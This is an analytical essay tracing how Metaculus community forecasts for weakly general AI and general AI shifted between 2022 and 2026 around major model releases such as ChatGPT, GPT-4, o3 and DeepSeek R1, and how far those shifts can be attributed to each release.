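*Mantic Monday 4/18/22* also raised a problem with attributing the fall to any one model. The forecast wait for a weakly general system had shrunk from about 20 years to about 10, but the post judged none of the new systems a bigger advance than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E. It counted four or five equally exciting results in the past decade. If each one halved the remaining time, the forecast wait would soon approach zero.

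In the spring of 2022, three laboratories reported progress within nine days, on training efficiency, reasoning and images. Chinchilla also suggested that developers could get much better models from the computers they already had. Together these results were evidence that progress was broad and that the next steps would cost less than expected, so they could justify a larger change in forecasts than any one of them alone. Before them, a forecaster who saw GPT-3 as an isolated success might have expected a pause.

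How much the clustering itself should count depends on its cause. A commenter on the *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* thread noted that laboratories tend to announce results together before major conferences, but could not find a deadline that clearly explained that week. If conference timing caused the clustering, three results in nine days meant no more than the same three spread over a season, and forecasters who reacted to the pace of the announcements would have moved their forecasts too far.

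The readings can't be used to separate the effects of Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2, because forecasters were still absorbing all three when the median fell. DALL-E 2 was the least relevant to the criteria, since none of the four tests requires a system to create images. If it moved the forecast, it was because forecasters took it as a sign of general progress.

Minerva's effect is easier to isolate, and the model was directly relevant to one of the four tests, the mathematics section of the SAT. Between 22 June and 3 July, a period that included Minerva's announcement, the logged median moved from 5 March 2029 to 21 March 2029. Forecasters may not have had time to react in the three days between the announcement and 3 July, but even by the end of October the median had moved earlier by no more than about 15 months. Minerva read only text, while the question requires a system to work from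 images of the exam pages.

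## ChatGPT and GPT-4, November 2022 to mid-2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website for conversing with a language model, on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Between the end of October and late March, the median forecast date moved earlier by about three years on the weakly general AI question and by about seven years on the general AI question. Nobody appears to have published a dated median for either question between 31 October and 24 March, so it is hard to say how much of the change followed each release.

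### The readings before and after

The last readings before ChatGPT are from October 2022. In a review of AGI forecasts, the research group Epoch AI recorded a general AI median of 2039 on 11 October. For 31 October, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives medians of 2040 for general AI and 2028 for the weakly general question. The general AI median was therefore steady or moving slightly later that month, before its fall after ChatGPT's release.

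The next figures are from 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, when Leong wrote on two forums that Metaculus put weak AGI a little over two years away and AGI about ten years away. That implies medians of around mid-2025 and 2033. The post gives no exact dates, so the first median could be off by several months and the second by a year or more.

The undated article in The Decoder has more precise medians, January 2026 and October 2031. It mentions Microsoft's GPT-4 paper of 22 March 2023, and a blog had reposted its text by 18 July. It probably dates from late March or April rather than July, because it gives October 2042 as the weakly general median of about a year before. The median was near that date only in the first days of April 2022 and was already 2029 by July 2022.

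| Date | Release | Weakly general AI median | General AI median | Source of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2022 | | | 2039 | Epoch AI |
| 31 October 2022 | | 2028 | 2040 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | | | |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | | | |
| 24 March 2023 | | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | Leong |
| 22 March to 18 July 2023, probably by the end of April | | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |

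As in April 2022, a moderate shift in probability was enough to move the median by seven years. In the distribution that Epoch AI copied on 11 October, forecasters gave a 29% chance of general AI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2039. Interpolating between these figures gives a chance of roughly 35% before spring 2033. Raising that chance by about 15 percentage points would have moved the median to 2033.

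Between the end of October and spring, the median forecast wait roughly halved on both questions, although they have different tests. The weakly general median went from between five and six years away to two to three, and the general AI median went from about 17 or 18 years away to between eight and ten. One possible reason is that forecasters took the new systems as evidence about the overall speed of AI progress and did not work through each question's criteria.

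### What was new about ChatGPT

Much of what ChatGPT could do was familiar to people who followed AI closely. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had begun offering to developers in the spring of 2022. For ChatGPT, the company trained the model further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers, which made it better at following instructions and keeping up a conversation. Users no longer had to phrase a request as a passage for the model to continue, and they didn't have to pay or write code.

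Andrews and Farboodi begin their list of major releases with ChatGPT because it greatly increased public attention to AI. Attention can lead people to evidence they had not seen about when AGI will arrive, though it is not evidence itself. Some people had argued that forecasters should not change their dates after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because well-informed people had used similar models three years earlier and should have drawn their conclusions then. An anonymous commenter under Leong's LessWrong post replied that most people had no such access. To them, news about AGI had sounded like the hype for cryptocurrency scams, and they could tell whether a system worked only by trying it. On this account, forecasters were reacting in March to information that was new to them, even though some of the technology was older.

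The argument is reasonable for the public but weaker for Metaculus, where established forecasters had less to learn from ChatGPT than most of its users did. Many people who forecast AI on the site read LessWrong, where members had discussed GPT-3 at length since 2020, and anyone willing to register could use OpenAI's models by late 2021.

ChatGPT could also have affected the forecasts by changing the industry. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023, and Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. More money and competition could bring AGI sooner, so even a forecaster who had learned nothing new about the models had a reason to choose an earlier date. If this was the main effect, the medians should have fallen mostly in late January and February, whereas if people changed their forecasts after trying the chatbot, much of the fall should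 have come in December. Readings from those three months could distinguish the two explanations, but the published record has none for these two questions. The parity question's probability rose after ChatGPT's release, which is consistent with both explanations.

Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record on Metaculus and in forecasting contests, also published an update in the gap, based on AGI dates from eight of its members. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% who can consult experts. As of 21 January 2023, the team put the chance of such a system at 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Epoch AI, which combined the individual forecasts slightly differently, calculated a median of 2043.

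These dates were significantly earlier than the team's forecast of September 2022. According to Epoch AI, a large factor was a move from "outside-view" models, which rely on how often comparable breakthroughs have happened, to "inside-view" models, which extrapolate from current methods and computing power. ChatGPT may have encouraged that move, but a change of method is not a direct response to one product. The team's new probabilities, given after ChatGPT's release, were also almost the same as those on the Metaculus general AI question three months earlier, before the release (29% by 2030 and 63% by 2050). However, the two forecasts define general AI differently, and the team's definition has no robotics test.

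Another group was sceptical. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the participants in its 2022 tournament between November 2022 and February 2023. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and the AI specialists 20%. The survey defined AGI as cheap systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the economy to a similar degree, much more than either Metaculus question requires. The survey can't show whether ChatGPT changed anyone's mind, because the institute did not ask the same question before the release and did not separately report the answers given after it. The answers also depended on the wording. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or higher, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

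The Metaculus median for weakly general AI had already fallen by about 14 years in the seven months before ChatGPT's release. People later credited ChatGPT with more of the shortening in timelines than the Metaculus forecasts support. For example, a commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* dismissed the superforecasters' 2022 estimates because they predated the "dramatic shortening in timelines due to chatGPT". That description may fit public opinion and the views of some experts.

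### GPT-4's release date

By mid-March 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected GPT-4 to be announced within days. On a question that dschwarz (2022) opened on 27 December, the community's final estimate for the announcement was 18 March, four days after the actual date. That estimate probably dates from just before the announcement, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters expected in January. But it suggests that the release did not surprise them and that only GPT-4's abilities could have.

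Some people already knew of those abilities too. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, and had let outside experts test it. Microsoft had also used GPT-4 in its Bing chatbot since 7 February, though it confirmed this only on 14 March. Even if someone had published a reading from early March, it would therefore not be a clean baseline.

Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, 14 March, and Andrews and Farboodi treat the two releases as a single event. They measure the change in the forecast from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, which here means from about 21 February to 4 April. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds models whose weights anyone can download, including LLaMA, which Meta announced within the same window, on 24 February. Meta at first gave access only to approved applicants,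 but the weights leaked on 3 March. LLaMA was less capable than GPT-4, but it could still have influenced forecasts because it gave many more people a model to build on.

The window also includes 22 March, when a Microsoft paper described "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 and an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Forecasters could have responded to either of these as well as to GPT-4 itself. In comparison, no other model on Andrews and Farboodi's list came out within 15 trading days of ChatGPT's release.

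### GPT-4 and the resolution criteria

OpenAI published GPT-4's results on dozens of exams and benchmarks, some of them directly relevant to the Metaculus criteria. Its figures for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, show how much had changed.

| Question | Criterion | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | 590 of 800, about the 70th percentile | 700 of 800, about the 89th percentile |
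| Weakly general AI | 90% on Winograd schemas | 81.6% on the WinoGrande version | 87.5% on the WinoGrande version |
| Weakly general AI | Turing test at the Loebner silver level | No result | No result |
| Weakly general AI | *Montezuma's Revenge*, all 24 rooms | No result | No result |
| General AI | 90% average on the exam-style questions | 70% | 86.4% |
| General AI | 90% on APPS programming problems | No result | No result |
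| General AI | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | No result | No result |
| General AI | Assembly of a model car | No result | No result |

The clearest gain was on the SAT, where GPT-3.5 scored just below the required level and GPT-4 scored well above it, but the result did not strictly meet the criterion. OpenAI supplied images only for questions that needed them, not the full exam pages, and did not disclose whether GPT-4's training data had stayed within the limit on SAT exams.

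GPT-4 was 2.5 percentage points short on the pronoun test. OpenAI published no results for a Turing test or the video game, but both ChatGPT and GPT-4 could hold long, fluent conversations, so forecasters had good reason to expect that a developer could build a system to pass the easier version of the Turing test. A forecaster who read the criteria closely would have concluded that three of the four tests were within reach, and that the date now depended mostly on when somebody would get the same system to explore *Montezuma's Revenge*.

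The exam set was the general AI question's only criterion with a relevant score. *AI forecasting two years in*, which checks earlier predictions against the best results as of 30 June 2023, lists GPT-4's 86.4% as the highest on that set. GPT-4 had closed most of the gap between GPT-3.5's score and the required 90%, but no system had reached 90% by the middle of the year. OpenAI reported results on other programming tests, which were indirect evidence about APPS, but nothing on robotics.

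The median on the general AI question moved by more years, even though the new results did not address its hardest test, assembling a model car. Forecasters may have expected better language models to speed up robotics, for example by turning written instructions into plans. Many may also have had an ordinary idea of AGI in mind and paid little attention to the model car. The medians alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

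### Had the weakly general median begun to move later?

Leong's "a little over two years" on 24 March suggests a median in mid-2025. January 2026 was two years and nine months away, which most people would call nearly three years. If The Decoder's figure was recorded after Leong's, the median may have moved about half a year later within a few weeks of GPT-4's release.

But the evidence for this is weak. Leong was rounding, and the post's title rounds further, to two years. The article could also predate the post, since it could be from as early as 22 March, and in that case the median would have moved to an earlier date. The figures for general AI differ in the opposite direction from those for weakly general AI, with about 2033 in the post and October 2031 in the article. Loose rounding in the post is a simpler explanation for both differences than forecasters becoming more cautious about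 the easier question and more optimistic about the harder one in the same weeks.

Gabe M's plot under the post covers only the general AI question. Nobody in the thread pointed to a sudden drop in that forecast when ChatGPT or GPT-4 was released, and dsj's view that the forecasts had stayed fairly flat after early 2022 would make one unlikely. But the dated medians moved more than dsj's view suggests, from 2045 in April 2022 to 2040 in October 2022 and about 2033 in March 2023.

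### The forum discussion of March 2023

Leong called the new dates concerning and wondered whether they were the "fire alarm" for AGI. The phrase comes from a 2017 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no single event would make it socially acceptable for everyone to admit that AGI was close. On LessWrong, Ben Pace answered that a Metaculus forecast obviously could not have that effect, since most governments did not know the site existed. Lech Mazur suggested that governments might pay more attention to a YouGov poll of 3 April, in which 46% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race.

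Jonathan Yan asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft's researchers had seen sparks of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald quoted the four tests in reply and said the question was about those, not weak AGI in any broader sense. David Mathers added that none of the criteria required AI to automate all labour or scientific research. They were technical benchmarks that mattered little in themselves, but people presumed they correlated with important changes. Forecasts depended more on that presumption as developers got closer to passing the tests.

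Christopher King found an apparent contradiction between Metaculus questions. One question asked how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI would arrive, and its median was 42.6 months, or about three and a half years. But the medians in Leong's post put general AI about eight years after weak AGI, and those in The Decoder put it almost six years after. A superintelligent system should be able to pass the general AI tests, so it should not arrive before general AI. Another commenter attributed the mismatch to the questions' different criteria, but King thought the criteria still implied that superintelligent AI should not come first.

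Part of the gap may be an artefact, because different people answered each question and the median of a waiting time need not equal the difference between two median dates. For instance, a forecaster who expects weak AGI late may also expect the later stages to follow quickly. But a mismatch of two years or more suggests that the community had not thought through the three forecasts together, so it is risky to treat any one of them as its settled view.

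Guy Raveh went further and said the AGI forecasts were no more informative than a coin toss between two periods. Vasco Grilo looked up the platform's record on questions that had already closed. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

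A year before questions closed, the community prediction scored 0.145 over 334 questions on all subjects, but 0.254 over the 13 questions about AI, which was no better than always answering 50%. The separate Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 on the same 13 questions. Raveh's doubt therefore had some support, though 13 questions is a very small sample, and yes-or-no questions about the next year are a poor test of a date forecast that runs for decades. Epoch AI's staff had given the Metaculus forecast a weight of 0.23 out of 1 in their combination of judgement-based forecasts, against 0.40 for Samotsvety and 0.08 for a survey of AI researchers.

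On 26 March, a commenter called titotal posted the most detailed sceptical reply. Titotal predicted that AGI would not arrive within ten years, but that new uses of deep learning would create a bubble like the dot-com boom over the next couple of years. The bubble would fade or burst once people saw that the technology did badly without enormous datasets. Titotal also expected that deep learning would not take hold where errors cause serious damage, citing the unexpected difficulty of self-driving cars. People would keep using AI for what it did well, but AGI was at least decades away and would need conceptual breakthroughs or several orders of magnitude more computing power.

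In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard replied that it was too early to judge the bubble but that the prediction still looked good. As of early December 2026, the boom has clearly happened, but no bust has followed. The self-driving car example looks weaker than it did in 2023 because driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

The ten years do not end until March 2033. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus still listed both AGI questions as open, with medians of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. Its forecasters therefore thought it more likely than not that a system would meet the general AI criteria before titotal's deadline, although titotal did not say what would count as AGI. The question on weakly general AI was still open even though both of its median dates from spring 2023, mid-2025 and January 2026, had passed. This counts only mildly,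 if at all, against the 2023 forecasts, because a median allows an even chance of a later date and Metaculus could still rule that the criteria were met earlier.

### New forecasters

The number of people who had forecast on the weakly general AI question more than doubled in about a year, from 354 in mid-April 2022 to 747 by the time of the article in The Decoder. The 393 newcomers include people who joined well before ChatGPT, and nobody appears to have recorded the total around the end of November 2022. Epoch AI gives a figure of 314 for October 2022, but that is for the general AI question.

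Even a small share of the newcomers could have moved the median. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), a study that used Metaculus data, describes the same e^√n weighting that the platform uses now, so the formula was probably in place by early 2024 and perhaps in 2023. With 747 forecasts, the formula gives half of the weight to the newest 36 or so. If 100 people joined after October 2022 and nobody else updated, those 100 would have held about 86% of the weight. Their actual influence was smaller, because established forecasters also move to the front of the order when they update.

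The published accounts do not include the dates newcomers chose, so it is unclear whether newcomers moved the median earlier. People who signed up because ChatGPT had impressed them probably expected AGI soon, but the publicity may also have drawn sceptics who wanted to correct what they saw as hype.

Samotsvety's update is some evidence that experienced forecasters were also changing their views. Samotsvety is a closed team, so an influx of new members could not have caused the update. Newcomers may explain part of the fall on Metaculus between October and March, but its established forecasters probably contributed to it by changing their views too.

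## From the plateau of 2023 and 2024 to the reasoning models o1 and o3

After spring 2023, the median forecast on the general AI question almost stopped moving. The Decoder reported it as October 2031 that spring, and Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, put it at July 2031 at the start of 2025. The median had moved about three months earlier over 21 months. The time remaining until the median date fell from about eight and a half years to six and a half, nearly all of it because time had passed.

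AI companies released many new models in the meantime. Andrews and Farboodi list ten major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between July 2023 and August 2024, including Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, GPT-4o on 13 May and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June. The release calendar in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 3 on 18 April and Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July.

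### The plateau of 2023 and 2024

Few people published a median from the months in between. The May 2024 paper *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* gives 2032 for the general AI question, though that figure could be months older than the paper. If it means early 2032, the median was within a few months of its level in spring 2023. Andrews and Farboodi found at least some change around every release on their list, but the changes nearly cancelled out.

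The median on the weakly general AI question moved later, from January 2026 in spring 2023 to 11 December 2026 in a saved copy from around the end of 2024. The time remaining until the median date therefore shrank by only about nine months over roughly 20 months. The description of a play-money market on Manifold, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, gives another Metaculus median, 18 October 2025, from when the market opened. This reading is undated but close to the spring 2023 figures, so it probably comes from that year.

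Models improved at a fairly even pace during the plateau. Wiblin notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Epoch AI's index, which combines results on 40 benchmarks, rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024. A forecaster who had assumed that rate in spring 2023 had no reason to change their date when Claude 3 or GPT-4o came out. Progress on the exam-style questions in the general AI criteria was slow. GPT-4o scored 88.7% in May 2024, only about two points more than GPT-4 had 14 months earlier and below the required 90%.

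The plateau also shows how risky it was to extend the earlier fall. In the comments under Leong's 2023 post, Gabe M's steeper trend line implied that the wait for AGI would reach zero by the end of October 2023, when the median was probably still about eight years away. His gentler line gives a median of about 2030 for January 2025, only a year and a half earlier than the actual one. That match was luck, because the same line had been almost eight years too late in spring 2023 and got closer only by continuing to fall while the forecast stayed level.

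### How reasoning models work

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Earlier chatbots started writing their answer at once, whereas a reasoning model first writes out long working, in which it can try an approach, check it and start again. Users could already get some of this from older models with chain-of-thought prompting, but OpenAI trained o1-preview to do it.

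The training method is reinforcement learning. Developers give the model a large number of problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem many times, and the developers adjust it to make the approaches that succeeded more likely. Wiblin points out that each attempt provides little information, because the working may run to hundreds of pages but the model receives only a verdict of right or wrong at the end, not which steps helped. The method therefore uses a great deal of computing power for each improvement.

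A reasoning model also uses far more computing power when it answers a question. Its better results had two sources, better reasoning and more time to think, and at first outsiders could not tell how much each contributed. If most of the gain came from longer thinking, forecasters could expect less of it in later years. Developers had already gone from almost no thinking time to about a minute per question, and the world did not have enough chips to repeat an increase of that size several times for ordinary use.

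In the autumn of 2024, reasoning models looked promising but were not yet clearly ahead on the hardest problems. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists the best scores at the end of that year. On RE-Bench, seven machine-learning research problems on which an engineer's reference solution counts as 1, o1-preview scored 0.60. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 0.61 with a different set-up that cost about twice as much. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, o1-preview solved about 1% in preliminary tests and Claude about 2%. OpenAI did report a score above 90% for o1-preview on the exam-style questions, enough to meet the average that the general AI question requires.

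Nobody appears to have published a dated median for either question from September or October 2024, so the response to o1-preview is unknown. o1-preview would be one of the easier releases to study with Metaculus's own forecast history, because Andrews and Farboodi list no other major release between 13 August 2024 and 30 January 2025.

### The o3 announcement

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024. It published test results that day but did not release the model, so for several weeks forecasters had to rely on the company's figures.

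The most striking result was o3's score on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. Binksmith and colleagues put o3's score at about 24%, an estimate that allows for uncertainty about how much the model cost to run. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, they ran a survey in which 421 people forecast AI results for the end of 2025. Before o3 was announced, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score by then was lower than the score o3 achieved a year early. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts for FrontierMath and were generally more optimistic about RE-Bench too.

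This is better evidence of surprise than anything in the Metaculus medians, but it has limits. The group that answered after the announcement was not the same as the group that answered before it, and the organisers had recruited respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. People who joined late may already have been more optimistic. The published comparison also omits the question of when AI would outperform human workers at every cognitive task, so it does not show whether anyone changed their date for AGI. Finally, OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, so a careful forecaster had some reason to discount the score.

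Other gains were less surprising. Respondents expected models to score close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, by the end of 2025. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, compared with a record of 55% at the start of that month. The organisers said they did not count the figure because it was the best of five attempts.

### Two copies of the weakly general AI question

Two saved copies of the Metaculus question on weakly general AI seem to fall on either side of the news about o3, though a search index dates them to 21 and 30 December 2024, one and ten days after the announcement.

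| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 1,554 | 1,581 |
| Early quartile | 10 September 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
| Median | 11 December 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Late quartile | 5 October 2029 | 8 May 2029 |
| Chance of a date after early January 2200 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Date in the search index | 21 December 2024 | 30 December 2024 |
| Date on the stored page | 28 January 2025 | 2 March 2025 |

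The median in the second copy is 58 days earlier. Taken at face value, this means forecasters moved their date about two months earlier in the nine days after OpenAI announced o3.

The dates are too uncertain for that conclusion. The stored pages with these figures are dated five to nine weeks later than in the index, and the text may be older than either date, so the first reading could be from before the announcement or well after it. If the later dates are more accurate, the interval may include DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and several other releases. Only the order of the two readings is safe to infer, because the second copy has more forecasters.

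The number of forecasters is a weak check on the dates. A third copy, with 1,591 forecasters, is dated 22 February in the index and 26 March on the stored page. By the index dates, 27 people joined in nine days and ten in the next 54, whereas by the later dates the rate was steadier, with 27 in 33 days and ten in the next 24. The steadier pattern looks more natural, but a burst of newcomers after exciting news would produce the uneven one.

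Even if the index dates are right, 58 days is a small change that required a shift of only two or three percentage points of probability. Under the platform's present weighting formula, the 27 newcomers would have held about 30% of the weight if nobody else had updated. They could have moved the median by 58 days by giving about a 55% chance of arrival before mid-October 2026, when everyone before them gave 47 or 48%. The same median had moved much further overnight in April 2022.

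The late quartile moved five months earlier, but the early quartile moved only nine days earlier. Forecasters as a group had become less likely to expect a long delay but hardly more likely to expect a system within the year. The probability they gave to arrival after 2200 nearly doubled, so at least a few forecasters moved their forecasts later or joined as sceptics.

### The general AI question in early 2025

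The median on the general AI question moved further. In December 2024 forecasters gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, which agrees with the median of July 2031 that Wiblin gives for the start of 2025. A forum post from early 2025 puts the median around the middle of 2030, about a year before Wiblin's date, with quartiles of 28 December 2026 and 27 March 2039. In the Metaculus copy from no later than 22 February, with 1,499 forecasters, the median is 4 April 2030. Its lower quartile is about two and a half months earlier than the forum post's, and its upper quartile is about eleven months earlier.

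These readings fit a steady fall of about 15 months over roughly seven weeks. But neither Wiblin, who was looking back a year later, nor the forum post gives the day of the reading, so part of the gap between July 2031 and mid-2030 could come from imprecise dating. If the whole fall is real, it required a shift of between four and nine percentage points.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI median | General AI median | Source |
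|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2024 or earlier | | 2032 | *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* |
| December 2024 | | 2031 | Forum post |
| 21 December 2024 or 28 January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025 | | July 2031 | Wiblin |
| 30 December 2024 or 2 March 2025 | 14 October 2026 | | Metaculus |
| Early 2025 | | Mid-2030 | Forum post |
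| 22 February 2025 or earlier | | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 22 February or 26 March 2025 | 2026 | | Metaculus |

Between spring 2023 and early 2025, the median forecast date for weakly general AI became about nine months later, while the one for general AI became about 18 months earlier. The gap between them shrank from almost six years to three and a half.

One possible reason is the video game test, since better language models did not make it more likely that a developer would spend time on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Different people may also have answered the two questions. In the forum discussion *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, one commenter suggested that some forecasters on one question might not know about the other.

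### DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and the release of o3

The fall in the general AI median can't be credited to o3 alone, because the first weeks of 2025 brought so much other news. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. R1 showed that a second developer could build such a model and that the method would spread quickly. Björkegren notes that press reports attributed a large sell-off of shares in the chipmaker Nvidia on 27 January to R1. If investors took a week to react, Metaculus forecasters may well have taken longer. In Björkegren's data, the general AI forecast also moved by similar amounts around open-weight and closed releases, so R1's open weights are no reason to treat it as a lesser event.

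OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller version of o3, on 31 January. It was the first model in the new series that the public could try, but Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash the day before. Andrews and Farboodi use that 30 January date, while *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* dates Gemini 2.0 to 11 December, when Google first presented it. A window of 15 trading days on each side of the December date includes the o3 announcement, while the same window around the January date includes R1 and o3-mini instead. A researcher could therefore credit the same Google model with two quite different changes in the forecast.

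Wiblin recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses" within two or three years. Forecasters may have treated these statements as inside information or as advertising. The Metaculus median of April 2030 was about five years away, at the later end of Hassabis's range, and the question's criteria included a robotics test that none of the three mentioned.

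OpenAI released the full o3 on 16 April 2025. No published median is close enough to that date to show a response. The nearest earlier one is in the third copy of the weakly general AI question, which gives only the year, 2026. By the next dated reading of the general AI question, in October, the median had moved to 2033. Andrews and Farboodi do not include o3 among their events, but they include GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released two days before o3, so any response to o3 would show up in their data as a response to GPT-4.1.

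Forecasters probably learned less from the release than from the announcement, since OpenAI had published the main results four months before. The release also came two weeks after *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and then improves itself rapidly. Wiblin thinks the attention to that story definitely changed the mood. He adds that its writers expected a superhuman programmer about a year and a half later than the date in their story.

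### Why the medians moved by months

In his account, short timelines "swept the AI world" after o1 and o3. The Metaculus medians moved by about two months on one question and 15 months on the other. In the spring of 2022, they had moved by ten years or more.

The changes were smaller partly because a median less than two years away cannot fall by a decade. But they were also small as a share of the remaining time. That time shrank by about 9% between the two copies of the weakly general AI question, if the index dates are right, and by about a fifth on the general AI question in early 2025. On both questions, it had roughly halved between October 2022 and spring 2023.

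The criteria explain more, because o3's biggest gains were in mathematics and programming, and the weakly general AI question tests mathematics only at SAT level. GPT-4 could already do that well, so a model that solved research-level problems added almost nothing on that test. In March 2025, traders on the Manifold market gave a 29% chance of weak AGI by the end of the year. One was betting against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. That market required industry experts to agree that weak AGI had arrived, but its probability was close to the roughly 32% implied by the second Metaculus copy.

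Better programming was directly relevant to the APPS criterion in the general AI question, but developers had mostly stopped reporting APPS results, so forecasters had to guess how new models would score. The forum post from early 2025 used o3's software-repair score to estimate that it would probably solve more than half of the APPS problems; the criterion requires 90%. Its author expected robotics to be the last obstacle, and OpenAI's announcement included nothing about the robotics task of assembling a model car.

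Some people had also expected a result like this. When OpenAI announced o3, a LessWrong commenter reported leaving their forecast unchanged because they had already allowed for such a result after rumours in late 2023 about a secret OpenAI project called Q*. Another commenter argued that o3's main effect would be financial, because it made investors likely to pay for training systems costing $100 billion to $200 billion. This would bring AGI closer by a few years if funding would otherwise have run short. The size of the update therefore depended on how likely such a shortage had been, and the commenter was not sure.

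Neglect of old forecasts may also have slowed the response. A commenter in the discussion of the two Metaculus questions said it is hard to keep all your forecasts up to date and easy to forget them. Even people who follow AI closely can work from old figures. Binksmith and colleagues told their respondents that the best score on a cybersecurity benchmark was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1.

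The main disagreement was over how far the gains would spread. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and the mathematics and programming tests on which o3 did so well were of that kind. Earlier training that taught models to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well to almost everything users asked for, and Wiblin says many people in the industry expected the same of reasoning. o3 still could not reliably book a flight, but if they were right, it was an early sign of systems that could handle messy practical work.

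Forecasters could also infer an early date from o3 if they expected AI to speed up AI research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as a way to track the view that AI will automate AI research and then improve very quickly. People who held that view could take o3's programming results as strong evidence for early AGI, including the robotics, because they expected faster research to eventually solve that too. Those who expected each ability to need its own data and engineering could accept all of o3's scores and still keep a date in the 2030s.

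## Later dates in 2025 and the forecasts of 2026

Between February and October 2025, the median date on the general AI question moved from April 2030 to October 2033. By the end of 2026, it had returned to April 2030. The median date on the weakly general AI question was October 2026 in early 2025. It kept moving later until June 2026, when it reached June 2028, and then moved earlier, to September 2027.

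Most of these figures come from saved copies of Metaculus pages, some of which are hard to date. A copy that Longterm Wiki fetched on 20 March 2026 shows a weakly general AI median of 11 April 2028, at a time when the general AI median was August 2032. Another copy, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, gives a general AI median of April 2033 on 26 February. The copy with a weakly general AI median of 10 November 2027 almost certainly dates from November 2025, not August, because that median was still in April 2027 at the start of September.

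The dates of the four copies from summer 2025 come only from a search index. The copies' forecaster counts rise from 1,645 to 1,675 in date order, so at least the sequence is probably correct.

| Date | Release | Weakly general AI median | General AI median | Source of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude 4 | | | |
| 30 June 2025 | | 7 February 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
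| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | | | |
| 31 August 2025 | | 19 April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 5 September 2025 | | 16 April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 13 October 2025 | | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| Probably November 2025 | | 10 November 2027 | | Metaculus |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 | | | |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | | |
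| By 29 January 2026 | | | November 2033 | Wiblin |
| 26 February 2026 | | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 March 2026 | | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026, or possibly 26 July | | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
| 10 November to 6 December 2026 | | | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

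### When the medians moved in 2025

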